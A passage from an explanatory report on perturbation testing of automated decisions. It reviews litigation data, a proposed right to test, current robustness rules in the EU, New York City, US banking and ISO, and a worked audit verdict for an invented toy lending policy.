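The proposal draws on 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, of which 120 had ended. Among these 120, claimants with partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 56 of 58 cases, those with full access in 45 of 51, and those without access in one of 11. The six failures with full access were all in cases against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability. None of the 58 partial-access cases involved that immunity.

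These figures don't show that access causes claims to succeed. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove, and Stewart acknowledges that this kind of selection almost certainly affects the results. One researcher classified all the cases. The rule for borderline cases was to record partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, and no access if their allegations were general. This rule tends to put stronger claims in the group with access. The paper also says in one place that a dispute about LinkedIn's salary estimates involved access, and in another that it didn't.

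The data provide even less evidence about testing with altered inputs. "Partial access" meant that claimants had seen the system's outputs or could infer patterns from overall figures, not that they could submit altered applications. The argument for a right to test is therefore mainly about fairness, as Stewart also says, because people can't effectively challenge a decision they can't check.

Stewart wants regulators to define which changes should make no difference, and suggests these classes:

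| Area | Examples of permitted changes |
|---|---|
| Employment | Names, date formats, different terms for the same skill, "25 years" or "extensive" experience |
| Credit | Address formats, transliteration of names, job descriptions, hourly or annual income |
| Healthcare | Synonyms for symptoms, "chronic" or "ongoing", alternative medical terms |
| Content moderation | Formal or informal wording, dialect, direct or indirect phrasing |

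Some of these equivalences are open to dispute. Stewart imagines a rule-making process in which lenders object that hourly and annual income are not equivalent because hourly workers have different risks. The lenders would have a point, since \$20 an hour amounts to \$40,000 a year only if the applicant works 2,000 hours. The imagined regulator accepts changes to names and addresses but leaves income to case-by-case decisions, in which the lender has to justify treating the two descriptions differently.

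The paper illustrates the difficulty with an invented job applicant, a 58-year-old woman whose score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.60. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" on her CV with "Spring Boot, REST" raises the score to 0.69, but these are different technologies, and an employer might need the newer ones. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which looks more like age discrimination. But if the CV still lists 25 years of experience, it now contradicts itself, and the contradiction may be what raised the score.

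Stewart would have an independent adjudicator decide whether a difference should be irrelevant and, if so, whether the organisation's reason for treating it as relevant is legitimate. Requiring the organisation to provide that reason is sensible because a lender, unlike an applicant, has repayment records that could show whether a difference predicts risk. To discourage organisations from treating test queries differently from real ones, Stewart also proposes logs, penalties, and unannounced tests by public agencies using changes that aren't on the standard list.

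### What the rules require

The main rules and standards that a lender or employer might cite don't require ablation, rotation or embargo tests. Among the laws, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't specify a test, a set of changes or an acceptable flip rate. It leaves measurement methods to future work that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness figures.

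Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness under the Act as resilience against disruptions to performance and identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded robustness test reports as one way to demonstrate compliance. Article 15 itself doesn't mention such reports, so this is the institute's interpretation. A perturbation test could be good evidence of compliance, but a provider that assesses its own system would usually also choose the test.

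These duties don't apply yet. The European Union had planned to introduce them in August 2026 and August 2027, but postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

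New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of an automated hiring or promotion tool no more than a year before an employer uses it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, or how highly it scores them. The law doesn't require anyone to change an application and run it again. Stewart points out that such a population-level audit doesn't help an applicant contest her own rejection.

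US bank guidance used to be more specific about testing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), recommended sensitivity analysis where appropriate, including changing several inputs at once and trying extreme values. It also called for a review at least once a year and validation after material changes. Federal regulators withdrew this framework on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

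The replacement guidance doesn't mention sensitivity analysis and leaves the choice and timing of tests largely to the bank. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents, simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. It therefore covers neither a generative language model that reads loan applications nor the toy lending policy.

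ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, published in 2023, covers how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties. The series is voluntary, so it binds a lender only if a law, contract or regulator refers to it.

| Rule or standard | Position in October 2026 | Perturbation tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Requires robustness but no particular test |
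| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Requires a comparison between groups, not altered applications |
| US bank guidance | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable | Leaves the choice of tests to the bank |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Describes methods for assessing robustness |

A lender can therefore comply with a rule about robustness without knowing whether a missing credit report would change its decisions. If a company cites compliance with one of these rules as proof of robustness, a customer should ask which tests it ran.

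### When a verdict expires

Any change to the policy, such as a new threshold, a different data provider or a new way of filling in missing inputs, can make a test result obsolete. Some results can also become obsolete when the software hasn't changed. For example, a limit on the flip rate can stop being valid when the mix of applicants changes. An exhaustive check of a fixed formula remains valid as long as the formula and its software stay the same.

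A lender that uses an outside company's model may not know when the company updates it. The lender can store a small set of test cases and run them every month. If a previously stable answer changes, the lender should investigate and probably repeat the audit. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence, because an update may affect only cases that aren't in the set.

### A verdict for the toy lending policy

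The model verdict below comes from an invented audit of the toy policy. Five inputs that are each favourable or not give 32 possible combinations, so the auditor can test them all, but can test only a sample of applicants' names.

| Part of the verdict | Overclaiming version | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The lender's AI" | Version 1.0 of the points formula, with a threshold of 40 and no points for missing inputs |
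| Cases | "All applicants" | All 32 combinations of inputs, and 299 applications drawn at random from those received between January and June 2026 |
| Changes | "Irrelevant or missing data" | All 120 orders of the inputs, every possible removal of inputs, and one random name change per sampled application, using an agreed list |
| Passed tests | "Robust and unbiased" | No change of order or name changed a decision, and the policy approved nobody without favourable proof of income |
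| Detection limit | Not stated | Complete for the listed orders and removals. For names, the flip rate is below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Failures | "None" | In 17 of the 21 combinations that lead to approval, removing one favourable input can reverse the decision |
| Access | "Independently tested" | The lender provided the test interface. Its answers matched 120 decision letters from a consumer group, which were not a random sample |
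| Not tested | Not stated | Outdated credit reports, indirect effects of nationality, and whether borrowers repay |
| Expiry | Not stated | 30 September 2027, or earlier if the formula, software, data sources, treatment of missing inputs or mix of applicants changes |

The 17 failures follow from the formula. Fourteen of the 21 approved combinations include only one proof of income, and removing it causes a refusal. Another three include both proofs but only one of the other three inputs, so removing that input leaves 30 points. The remaining four can lose any single input and still reach 40.

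These results refute a claim that the policy never refuses an applicant a loan because of one missing document. They don't necessarily show a fault, because the lender may want to refuse applicants who can't document their income. The lender could still ask them for the missing document before refusing.

The name test has a 95% chance of finding a flip rate of 1%, but about a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one application in 1,000. The word "unbiased" also covers much more than names, including any disadvantage to foreign workers from the employer's confirmation.

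Most applicants won't read the full verdict, so the lender's public summary should include the main failure as well as the passes. It could read: "In an audit of version 1.0, changing the order of the documents did not change any decision, and neither did changing the name on 299 applications. A single missing document can still lead to a refusal."
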